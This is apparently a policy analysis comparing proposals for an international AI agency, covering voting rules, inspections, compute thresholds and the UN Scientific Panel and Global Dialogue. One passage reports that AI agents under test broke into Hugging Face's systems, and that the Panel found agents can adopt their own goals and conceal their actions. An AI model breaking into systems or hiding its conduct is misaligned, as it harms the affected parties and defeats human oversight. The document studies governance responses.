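FATF's standards apply far beyond the countries that write them. In 2023 it had 39 members, mostly high-income countries, and each had an effective veto because they decided by consensus. According to *The participation of low and middle-income countries* (Maslen 2023), the standards applied to more than 200 jurisdictions. Most non-member jurisdictions take part through nine regional bodies, which may attend FATF's meetings and join its working groups. Maslen found little public information about how much influence this gives them.

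A FATF listing puts pressure on a country even when FATF calls for no penalty. According to FATF (2026), countries on its "grey list" have promised to fix weaknesses within an agreed time. But U4, an anti-corruption research center, warns that banks and donors may see the listing as a sign of danger and pull back, which would most affect poorer countries that rely on aid. Being refused an IAIO certificate would be harsher, since refusal is meant to cut off trade. The Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model* calls FATF an attractive template but doubts that its system of listing countries would transfer easily to AI safety. It adds that the risks from advanced AI may differ between regions.

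Trager and colleagues respond by proposing board seats for non-frontier states, input from all UN members on the design, and technical help for countries that need it. They also want the IAIO or another body to share safe AI technology. But they allow for a smaller group to start first. In a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could agree on the standards and then use trade policy to push others to join.

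## Agencies modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons inspection

Trager and colleagues wanted to keep international inspectors out of AI companies. Three months before their paper appeared, in May 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had called for an IAEA for superintelligence, an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment once a project passed some threshold of capability or computing power. Klein and Patrick (2024) open the Carnegie paper on regime complexes with this proposal. The founders' post does not mention an assembly, board or voting rule.

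António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported the idea within weeks and called for a global AI watchdog in July, according to *The AI power paradox*. He left its structure to the member states, which would have to create it. The debate therefore first treated the IAEA as a model for inspection and left open who would direct the inspectors.

### Starting soft

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, revised their earlier proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. Governments would found the organization, but companies and academics would also take part, and it would discuss policy and set standards. The proposal covers AI in general, including medical diagnosis and predictive policing. Their main argument is that national AI rules affect people abroad, while national lawmakers have little ability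 or reason to deal with those effects.

Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Goldsmith, a computer scientist, borrow a distinction between hard and soft law from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. Hard law has binding rules that are precise, or that a court or regulator can make precise, and it gives a third party authority to interpret and enforce them. Law is softer when it is weaker in any of these respects. Hard law makes a state's promise more credible, because breaking it has more serious consequences, and it discourages constant renegotiation.

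Erdélyi and Goldsmith nonetheless favor starting with a soft, informal organization, probably because states can join one quickly, without ratifying a treaty or giving up authority, and can make its rules binding later. By 2020 they were also open to using an existing body, such as the OECD's AI observatory or the Global Partnership on AI.

Starting with an organization that can only persuade makes the first two of the five questions, on membership and board seats, much easier. Powerful members need little protection from being outvoted in such an organization, so it can admit every state and postpone the argument over board seats. Members will face that argument again as soon as they want binding duties or inspections, and by then the states that lead in AI may have less reason to accept either.

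### Christoph's four organs

Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, starts instead with a treaty. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, commissioned the report. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above human level across many kinds of intellectual work. Under UN auspices, IAIGO would enforce a global moratorium on unauthorized AGI development, coordinate an international research program and supervise deployment. Christoph expects IAIGO to take five to seven years to set up.

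| Organ | Who sits on it | Term | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All member states, with companies and civil society | Four years | Sets strategy, approves budgets, elects the Executive Council, ratifies major policies |
| Executive Council | Leading AI nations, private-sector leaders, rotating members from other regions | Three years, at most two terms in a row | Runs the organization, enforces its rules, acts in emergencies |
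| Scientific Advisory Board | Researchers, engineers, specialists in safety and ethics | Five years, then a two-year gap | Approves research proposals, develops safety tests |
| Ethics and Equity Commission | Ethicists, social scientists, civil society leaders, people from marginalized communities | Six years, with a third of the seats rotating every two years | Writes ethical guidelines, oversees the sharing of benefits |

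The first two organs are a universal assembly and a board of capability holders. Unlike in the IAEA, companies sit in both. Both organs must approve the annual budget, so each can block the other's spending.

In one passage the Assembly elects the Council, but in another IAIGO allocates Council seats to the nations and corporations with advanced AI, as an incentive to join. If the Assembly can reject a candidate, these seats are closer to the OPCW's industry seats, and a major power could lose its place as Russia did. Otherwise, they are designated seats and the election is a formality.

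The term limit would be harmless if it applied to individual delegates, but if it applied to states, it would force the United States and China off the Council after six years, which would defeat the purpose of reserving influence for them.

### How the weighted votes work out

Christoph's Assembly sorts member states into three tiers with different voting weights, instead of giving each state one vote. States with advanced AI form the first tier and get 100 base votes each, plus more in proportion to their technological contributions. Second-tier states get 50 each, plus more based on population, and third-tier states get 25 each. Companies and civil society share 200 votes. Critical decisions need two-thirds of all weighted votes, while procedural decisions need a simple majority.

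Suppose IAIGO had 180 members, with five in the first tier, 45 in the second and 130 in the third. The base votes would be:

- **First tier:** 5 × 100 = 500, or 8% of the total
- **Second tier:** 45 × 50 = 2,250, or 36%
- **Third tier:** 130 × 25 = 3,250, or 52%
- **Companies and civil society:** 200, or 3%

The five AI powers would do better than under equal voting, which would give them less than 3% of the votes, but they would still fall far short of the third needed to block a critical decision. To reach a third together, each would need about 470 more votes, even if the second tier received none for population. The balance of power would therefore depend mostly on how IAIGO measured "technological contributions". IAEA members have argued for decades over a similar phrase, "most advanced", which affects only who sits on the IAEA's Board, whereas IAIGO's measure would affect every vote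 in its Assembly.

To prevent domination, Christoph caps the voting power that any member or coalition may exercise at 40%. In this example, the cap would first restrict the third-tier states, which together hold 52%. It would not restrict a bloc of AI powers with 39%, which could already veto any critical decision. "Coalition" also needs a narrow definition, because if it covered everyone who voted the same way, no proposal could win a majority.

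The Council's voting rule matters even more, and Christoph describes it inconsistently. In the main account, the Council decides by qualified majority, with no vetoes, but the section on emergencies refers to its "usual consensus requirement". Under consensus, any AI power on the Council could block action against itself.

### Inspections and penalties

IAIGO's monitoring would start with a global registry of high-performance computing hardware, using data from chip makers and cloud providers. Developers would submit records of their computation, datasets, algorithms and tests. Inspectors would visit high-risk facilities every quarter and others once a year, and 30% of all inspections would be unannounced. Outside auditors would rotate every two years to keep them from growing too close to the companies they checked. Trager and colleagues feared that this kind of access would leak secrets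 to rivals. Christoph proposes vetting staff and restricting who sees sensitive information, which would reduce that risk but not remove it.

The compute thresholds look much too low. Christoph associates AGI with computing resources above 10¹⁸ operations per second and training runs above 1,000 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day, so the training threshold is

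1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10²² operations.

Christoph's training limit is less than a tenth of the 10²⁴ operations that Trager and colleagues used as an example. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took more than three times as much computation as Christoph's limit. The hardware limit corresponds to roughly a thousand of the leading AI chips of 2024, which could reach the training limit in a day at full speed. With these limits, IAIGO would have to inspect a great many ordinary projects or raise the limits almost immediately.

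An AGI system would also need a certificate before deployment. It would have to respect its ethical constraints in more than 99.99% of 10,000 test scenarios, which allows no failures, and obey every emergency shutdown command. Auditors would then watch it under controlled conditions for at least three months.

Penalties would depend on the violation:

- **Unauthorized AGI development or deliberate evasion of monitoring:** loss of access to computing power, trade restrictions on AI hardware, fines and possible criminal prosecution. An offender could get the restrictions lifted after 24 months of full compliance.
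- **Failure to report significant computing use, or incomplete safety protocols:** compulsory audits, a temporary halt to research and fines.
- **Late reports and minor procedural lapses:** a plan to correct the problem and closer monitoring.

An independent panel would hear appeals within 30 days, and a tribunal of nine judges would make the final decision in disputes. In an emergency, the Council's chair and two deputy chairs could order the shutdown of a dangerous system or restrict computing access worldwide, and the full Council would review the order within 48 hours.

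These powers would work best against a company whose government cooperates. IAIGO would have no means of its own to switch off a data center in a country that refuses. For action against states, Christoph would rely on the UN Security Council, which can impose binding measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but the United States and China can each veto them. Christoph criticizes the veto for causing deadlock and leaves it out of IAIGO's design, but enforcement against states would still be subject to it.

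The plan also gives the inspected states a large part in running the inspections. Christoph suggests that the United States and China could jointly lead the verification program, and that major AI powers and technology companies could finance the system for tracking computing hardware. Joint leadership might persuade the two countries to join, since each could watch how the other was being checked. It would also let them work together to weaken any inspections that both found inconvenient.

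### Restraint, bans and reporting

Whether the leading states would want the inspections to work depends on what each gains by cheating. Christoph compares the situation to the stag hunt from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag and leaves only if he doubts that the other will stay. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

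Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Of the five questions, this mainly addresses review rights.

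If they are right about the incentives, inspections would work mainly by reassuring each side that the other is complying, and the weakness of the penalties would matter less. That reassurance is likely to be enough for a government that believes racing could end in disaster for everyone. If a government expects to win the race and control the result, secret development will look attractive, and inspections will need to be backed by a credible penalty.

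In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) draw on the control of infectious diseases as well as nuclear weapons. Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, chaired The Elders, a group of former leaders, when it warned in *Elders urge global co-operation* that the AI industry could not be left to regulate itself.

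Nuclear safeguards rely on inspectors, while the World Health Organization's (WHO's) rules on outbreaks rely mainly on states to report what they find. The WHO also has an assembly and a board, but the assembly elects every member of the board, and no country gets a seat for its technical capability. Powerful states can accept that arrangement more readily when the board does not send inspectors into their facilities.

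Both authors also backed a declaration calling for binding limits on AI. It names possible subjects for bans, including lethal autonomous weapons, AI that copies itself and the use of AI in nuclear command, but does not propose particular laws, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN to Establish Binding Global AI Safeguards by 2026*. The chemical weapons treaty is also based on a list of forbidden acts. For AI, such a list would require several kinds of inspection, because a chip registry might help find a large training run but would not show whether a government had connected an AI system to its nuclear command.

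### Iran, Syria and Russia

The IAEA and OPCW both have inspectors, boards and decades of experience, but both have struggled to enforce their rules. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines three cases in which enforcement ran into difficulty at different points.

Iran had a secret nuclear program in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The IAEA missed it at first and inspected it only after whistleblowers exposed it. Once inspectors had evidence, the IAEA's Board did its job by finding a violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and reporting Iran to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, and later a deal that took effect in 2016, under which Iran scaled back its program and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. In 2018 one powerful state, the United States, changed its policy and badly weakened the deal by withdrawing and reimposing sanctions.

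In 2021 the OPCW found that Syria had broken the chemical weapons ban, and its assembly of member states suspended some of Syria's privileges in the organization. Enforcement went no further because tougher measures needed approval from the UN Security Council, a separate body where Russia supported Syria and had a veto.

In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and imposed sanctions. Wasil notes that the OPCW opened no official investigation into the alleged violations. Russia had lost its elected seat on the Executive Council in 2023 but remained a member of the OPCW. The OPCW can launch a challenge inspection at about twelve hours' notice, but only if a member state requests one. The process never reached the stage where the Council could approve or block anything.

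Iran and Syria were not great powers, and Syria needed one to protect it. A state accused before a board of AI powers might be a member of that board, and if it were the United States or China, it would also have a veto in the Security Council. The Russian case is therefore the closest of the three precedents, and the inspectors did less there than in the other two.

Some voting rules would make it harder for a suspected state to block an inspection or a finding. The OPCW requires a three-quarters vote to stop a challenge inspection and gives the suspected state no vote, so that state needs 31 others on its side. With the consensus rule that appears in part of Christoph's plan, it could stop the inspection alone. The IAEA's Board decides most questions by simple majority, which also prevents one designated member from blocking a finding. On a board with only a handful of members, though,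 the suspected state and two or three allies might be enough to block one.

An AI agency could also send its inspectors' findings to the board and all member states at the same time. States without frontier AI would then learn of a suspected breach even if the AI powers preferred to keep it secret. Inspectors would have to leave out technical details that could help others copy a system, but they could still report that a facility had refused access or exceeded a limit. Penalties could take effect automatically unless the board voted to stop them, as in the strong version of the certification plan.

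None of these rules can keep a great power in an agreement it has decided to leave. Wasil still favors international verification, but with a modest goal. He argues that compliance with any agreement changes with politics, so an AI agreement should aim to provide time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, for research on controlling advanced systems. By that standard, an agency could succeed even if it eventually broke down, as long as the research was finished first.

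### Can inspectors count AI?

A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium and check the amount against the records. AI software is much easier to copy, share or steal than a physical asset, as GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* points out, and midrange models can run on computers that rent for a few dollars an hour. Stealing a copy of a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

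Christoph accepts that AI, unlike nuclear material, can spread through digital networks. He even writes that developing AGI does not require rare materials or centralized facilities. If that were true, his registry of computing hardware would miss much of what it was supposed to find.

The best reply is that inspectors should count the hardware used to build the most capable models rather than the models themselves. Computing power can be measured, and only a few companies have enough of it to work at the frontier, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) likewise stresses that frontier development depends on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that once inspectors have found a data center, an agreement could require its operator to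 hand over logs of how it used the machines.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, provides the most detailed support for this reply. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics and still concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technical advances. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need large investments in developing and installing monitoring equipment.

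This seems a good answer for large training runs and for AI services that run in big data centers, but a poor one for a finished model that someone has stolen or published. So an agency would have to act mainly while a model was being trained, and make sure that developers guarded it well afterwards.

The answer also gets weaker as training becomes cheaper, a problem Ho and colleagues had already raised. Christoph would let IAIGO lower its thresholds quickly in response. But each reduction would bring in more facilities, and quarterly visits would then require many more inspectors.

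Technical evidence cannot determine how much risk of cheating a government will accept. An article in War on the Rocks cites the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, in which the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Each side's figure was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without intrusive inspections. A first AI agreement might make a similar compromise by covering only the largest data centers.

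## The UN advisory body's 2024 recommendations and the panel and dialogue that followed

Guterres supported a global AI watchdog in 2023 but left its design to governments. That October he convened an expert group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose terms of reference allowed it to recommend the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposes seven lighter measures instead of an agency and leaves open the option of creating one if the risks grow. The UN General Assembly has since created versions of two of these measures, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue open to every state.

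Guterres picked the 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They worked in government, business, academia and civil society, and James Manyika of Google was one of the two chairs. They served in a personal capacity and presented their report as a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in full. These terms probably helped them finish within a year, but also meant that no state with frontier AI had accepted any of their conclusions.

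### Who is missing from existing initiatives

The advisory body checked which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the Council of Europe's drafting group for an AI convention, statements by the Global Partnership on AI and by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

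| Regional group | UN members | In none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| **Total** | **193** | **118** |

The seven countries that joined all seven initiatives are the members of the G7. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which hardly any other country could have joined. The figure of 118 countries that joined none is stronger evidence, because joining any one initiative would have taken a country out of that group. Another 44 countries had joined just one or two. The count leaves out UN texts, including two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. It also records only who endorsed a document, which is little evidence of a country's own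 AI laws.

A board chosen only by capability would leave out many more states. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from the UN scientific panel's first report. All other countries share the remaining 10% or so, so six of the seven countries that joined every initiative would have trouble passing a strict test of computing power.

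### The seven recommendations

None of the advisory body's recommendations would create a binding duty for a state or a company.

| Recommendation | Who takes part | Who decides | What it asks of states and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Volunteer experts in a personal capacity | The experts, working independently | Nothing binding; its reports inform policy |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Participants exchange practices and discuss the panel's reports | Voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents |
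| AI standards exchange | Standards bodies, technology companies, civil society, members of the panel | Participants keep a register, assess standards and identify gaps | Nothing binding |
| Capacity development network | UN-affiliated centers that train officials, researchers and entrepreneurs | The UN's AI office would define the network's initial governance | Voluntary cooperation |
| Global fund for AI | Public and private donors, and countries short of computing power, data or skills | An independent board | Voluntary contributions of money, computing time or models |
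| Global AI data framework | Countries at different levels of development, with UN and other agencies | A process started by a body such as the UN's trade law commission | Model contracts and technical arrangements, with no need for binding law |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | UN staff, some on loan from other agencies | The Secretary-General, to whom the office reports | Nothing binding; it coordinates and advises |

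The fund's board is the only one whose membership the report describes in any detail. Its members would come from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies, and no one would get a seat for being able to build frontier AI. Large donors might still expect influence, since the fund would depend on them for computing power and models. The fund would pay for shared computers that can train small and medium-sized models, such as ones that advise farmers in their own language, but it would not guarantee anyone access to the most advanced hardware.

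The standards exchange would sort through existing AI standards, of which there are now too many, and leave the writing of new ones to the existing standards bodies. The main international bodies had published 3 AI standards by 2018 and 117 by June 2024, and these standards often use words such as "fairness" and "safety" without an agreed definition.

The recommendations come closest to addressing frontier AI in a list of tasks for the AI office's first year. The first suggested priority for the policy dialogue is to set out risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues' certification plan would require the same work before anyone could be certified, so the dialogue could prepare for a stronger regime without committing anyone to join it.

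### "An international AI agency?"

The report discusses a stronger institution in a closing passage headed "An international AI agency?". It says that if the risks become more serious and more concentrated, states might have to consider a body with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement. It lists six possible functions:

- developing standards and norms for AI safety
- monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights or the laws of war
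- receiving and investigating reports of incidents and misuse, and reporting serious breaches
- verifying that states comply with their international obligations
- coordinating accountability, emergency responses and remedies after safety incidents
- promoting cooperation on peaceful uses

The passage mentions enforcement at the start, but the closest of its six functions is coordinating accountability, and none specifies who could punish a violator. It also proposes no assembly, board or voting rule, and says only that states would need a design tailored to AI. States would therefore have to settle most of the five questions when they negotiated the agency's founding treaty.

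The advisory body says it did not recommend an agency in 2024 mainly because its consultations had persuaded it that nobody had yet made the case for one with enforcement powers, and because governments had little interest in an expensive new organization. The members also wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year. These are judgments about politics and could change quickly.

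The report has a more lasting objection to copying the IAEA. Nuclear energy involves specific materials and well-defined processes, much of it under state control. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and the report expects weapons using AI to be neither. This objection, like the difficulty of counting copied software, applies more to finished models than to training runs. The report is more favorable to ICAO and FATF, the aviation and money-laundering bodies, which it calls useful templates because countries that ignore their standards face real consequences.

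Three developments might justify starting work on an agency:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the report said no AI system showed in 2024

The first of these is very easy to meet, since it requires only a "prospect", which OpenAI's founders had already described in 2023. The other two would be met late, perhaps too late to be of much use. Christoph expects an agency with inspectors to take five to seven years to set up, and AI systems change a great deal in that time. The advisory body warned that waiting for a threat to emerge may make any response too late. It proposed a "watching brief", in which the scientific panel would commission research on the question and the policy dialogue would become a place to share information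 about incidents. The passage does not assign either of them to announce that a threshold has been crossed, and only member states could start a formal process.

### What the General Assembly created

On 22 September 2024, three days after the advisory body released its report, the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a panel and a dialogue. Negotiating the details took another eleven months, and the Assembly adopted them without a vote on 26 August 2025 in its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

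| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 40 experts, serving three years in a personal capacity | All governments, with other "relevant stakeholders" |
| **Appointment** | The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list; the General Assembly appoints | The General Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each meeting |
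| **Mandate** | Assess existing research in one summary report a year, with thematic briefs as needed | Discuss cooperation and share practices for up to two days a year |
| **Output** | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" findings | A summary by the co-chairs |
| **Limits** | Civilian AI only; no UN employees; members must disclose conflicts of interest | Civilian AI only |

The Dialogue is open to all states, like a universal assembly, but has almost none of an assembly's powers. It cannot refuse a budget or elect a board. The co-chairs of its second meeting must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which is the closest the Dialogue comes to a collective decision.

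The Panel is similar in size to a board, but its selection rule is nearly the opposite of designating seats. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China can have at most two experts each, which together would be a tenth of the Panel. The Secretary-General also had to take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. This seems a sensible rule for a body that judges evidence, because its findings would carry less weight abroad if the countries with the most AI researchers filled most of the seats.

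The General Assembly created less than the advisory body had asked for. The Dialogue meets once a year instead of twice, and the Panel does not have to publish quarterly digests. More importantly, the resolution's seven topics for the Dialogue do not include sharing AI incidents, which was half of the advisory body's plan for noticing danger early. The ban on military topics also removes part of what an agency would have to monitor. The resolution carries out none of the other five recommendations, though the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies now does some of the work intended for the AI office. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel and Dialogue "within existing resources".

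The agreement of August 2025 had broken down by 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly voted on appointing the Panel. The United States requested the recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

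Ukraine, one of two countries that abstained, supported the Panel but objected to an expert Russia had nominated, citing the nominee's links with Russian institutions, including a role managing a large state-owned bank. The assembly's right of review is limited in practice, since it voted on all 40 names together and the Secretary-General had drawn up the list.

### The Panel and the Dialogue in 2026

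The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had about three months to write its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, which it released on 1 July. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may find that clear evidence comes too late. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize the Panel's work.

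The Panel avoided making recommendations but still drew political criticism. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the Panel's definition of AI, which borrows from the OECD and the European Union but gives even less prominence to the people who design and train the systems. He argues that the attempt at neutrality is itself political and could make it harder to hold developers accountable. His criticism of the definition is fair, although he acknowledges that the same report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

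The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part at working level, and a White House adviser stressed AI adoption and economic growth in a speech.

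The preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An assembly in which every state has a vote would therefore probably spend more time on access to computing power and skills than on controlling frontier systems. That interest in access could still be the basis of a bargain like the IAEA's, in which countries accept safety rules in return for help with the technology. But the IAEA asked for restraint from the same countries it helped. With frontier AI, the restraint would have to come from the United States and China, which need no such help.

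*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, found a similar pattern in the speeches. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights law, while the statement by the Group of 77 developing countries and China never mentioned human rights. In its assessment, universal access to AI was the only recurring theme that could produce commitments. It found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security.

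The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four points of "emerging convergence" from the co-chairs' summary: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for cooperation. These are broad enough for nearly any government to accept. The summary offers the UN as a "convening platform" for cooperation.

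The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its most pointed publication in September, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio said three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system for the first time: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel concluded that basic security practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the language the UN uses for threats to peace.

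This brief is strong evidence that the first threshold on the advisory body's list has been reached. That threshold required only the prospect of uncontrollable systems, and the Panel found no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents even now. The Panel has no mandate to recommend that governments start negotiating an agency in response, and the Dialogue was not due to meet for another seven months.

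### A council of states above the scientists

The Panel could publish that brief quickly because its findings need no approval from the UN or any government. While states were still negotiating the Panel's terms, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, including Trager, the certification plan's lead author, had suggested giving governments more control.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, put an AI Advisory Council of 40 states above an Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people. The two bodies would produce the annual report in stages:

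1. The Secretary-General proposes a slate of experts from open nominations, and the Council approves it. Nobody with direct ties to industry or government may sit on the Committee.
2. Four working groups study capabilities and risks, impacts, access, and sustainable development. Each may include up to three experts with industry ties.
3. The Committee drafts the annual report from the working groups' papers.
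4. The Council reviews the draft. States can add footnotes recording their dissent, and the Council can change the wording if two-thirds agree to each amendment.
5. The Council approves the final text by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds.

This proposal applies the assembly-and-board idea to science, with changes to both organs. The Council would represent the world's governments but seat only about a fifth of the UN's members. The smaller Committee would consist of people chosen for their knowledge and independence, with no seats reserved for AI powers. AI companies would have a separate advisory council.

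If all 40 states voted, 27 could rewrite a sentence and 14 could block the report, so the United States and China would need 12 allies to block it. This voting rule would protect a finding from a single government that disliked it much better than a consensus rule would, but it would offer little protection against a broad coalition that wanted to soften the finding. The Council would need something like the IPCC's rule on government changes to keep its votes from overriding the experts. The proposed publication schedule would also help. Working groups would release their drafts, including special reports on urgent topics, as soon as they had approved them, so anyone could see what the Council later changed in the annual report.

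The argument for the Council is that governments find it harder to dismiss a text they have approved themselves. The General Assembly chose an independent Panel instead, which seems the better choice for urgent findings, judging by the September brief. But it also means that no government has endorsed the Panel's findings. The two designs differ in how they balance scientific credibility and political legitimacy, the problem Oweke raises. A Council would probably have made little difference to the United States, which objected to the UN taking up the subject at all.

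### Norms or powers

A month before the advisory body began work, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023), a paper published by the UN's university, advised the body not to propose a technical regulator. Foundation models are AI models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, and today's frontier systems are the most capable of them. The paper argues that the UN should use its ability to bring countries together to build norms and consensus about these models.

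Hausenloy and Dennis give three main reasons:

- **Expertise:** a few private companies, mostly American, hold most of the computing power and safety knowledge that a regulator would need.
- **Testing:** evaluators try to draw out a model's abilities with prompts, but they can miss some and cannot prove that a model is safe. Months after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, outside researchers showed that it could be adapted to make music by producing pictures of sound.
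- **Precedent:** none of the existing international agencies would work for AI if simply copied.

The second reason applies to every regulator, including national ones, so it does not count against the UN in particular. The first is more specific to the UN, but it has weakened somewhat since 2023 because several governments now have institutes that test frontier models, and a UN agency could rely on them for much of the technical work.

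Hausenloy and Dennis propose fairly ambitious norms. They want the UN to hold consultations on how much global risk from AI is acceptable, call for a halt to dangerous research, and submit companies' safety plans to international scrutiny. The UN would also help poorer countries regulate AI and claim a share of its benefits. They describe this as a way to gain time until the capacity for technical regulation has grown. The advisory body reached much the same position a year later, and both left open the possibility of stronger institutions.

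The argument for giving the UN real powers is mostly about time. Norms depend on companies and governments choosing to follow them, and those that believe they are in a race have a reason not to. The Panel's dilemma supports this argument, since consensus may come only after the damage is done. In Geneva, Guterres called for far-reaching worldwide controls on AI, according to UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The leaders who signed the 2026 call for control of frontier AI want UN members to consider a new institution.

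The American vote against the Panel is a problem for supporters of both modest and stronger institutions. Supporters of modest bodies hoped these would attract every state, but the United States opposed even an expert panel with no binding powers. The Panel could still start work because it needs nothing from the United States. Inspectors, however, would need access to American data centers, which no General Assembly vote could secure. Participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues. One participant compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra conductor.

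For now, Hausenloy and Dennis are probably right about what the UN can do. Their plan is weaker on what happens next, because delay is useful only if someone uses it to build the capacity to inspect, and nobody at the UN has that task. The Panel may only assess existing research, and the Dialogue's future is uncertain. Its second meeting is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The resolution calls for annual meetings but lets the General Assembly reconsider both bodies at a review during the session that opens in September 2027. Participants in the same forum took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. The review would also be a good time to restore the incident sharing that the advisory body recommended, which would give states without frontier AI a regular way to learn about failures like the one at Hugging Face.

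## A 2025 plan that places an AI agency among three other institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the University of Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, combines an agency like the IAEA with national regulation, an agreement on advanced chips and a project to build frontier AI. Belfield finished the paper in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. Ho and colleagues also described four institutions in 2023, but theirs included a scientific commission and a safety laboratory, which have no counterpart in Belfield's plan.

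| Institution | Who takes part | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Governments with frontier developers, and the developers themselves | Checks training runs, data centers and releases | Each government |
| International AI Agency | Not fixed, but probably US allies without China | Sets standards, monitors compliance, shares access and benefits | Not specified |
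| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-producing states, and any state that meets the agency's standards | Keeps the newest AI chips from states that do not comply | The participating states, by no stated rule |
| Allied partnership | The United States, allied democracies and leading companies | Trains frontier models | The US government, after consulting the others |

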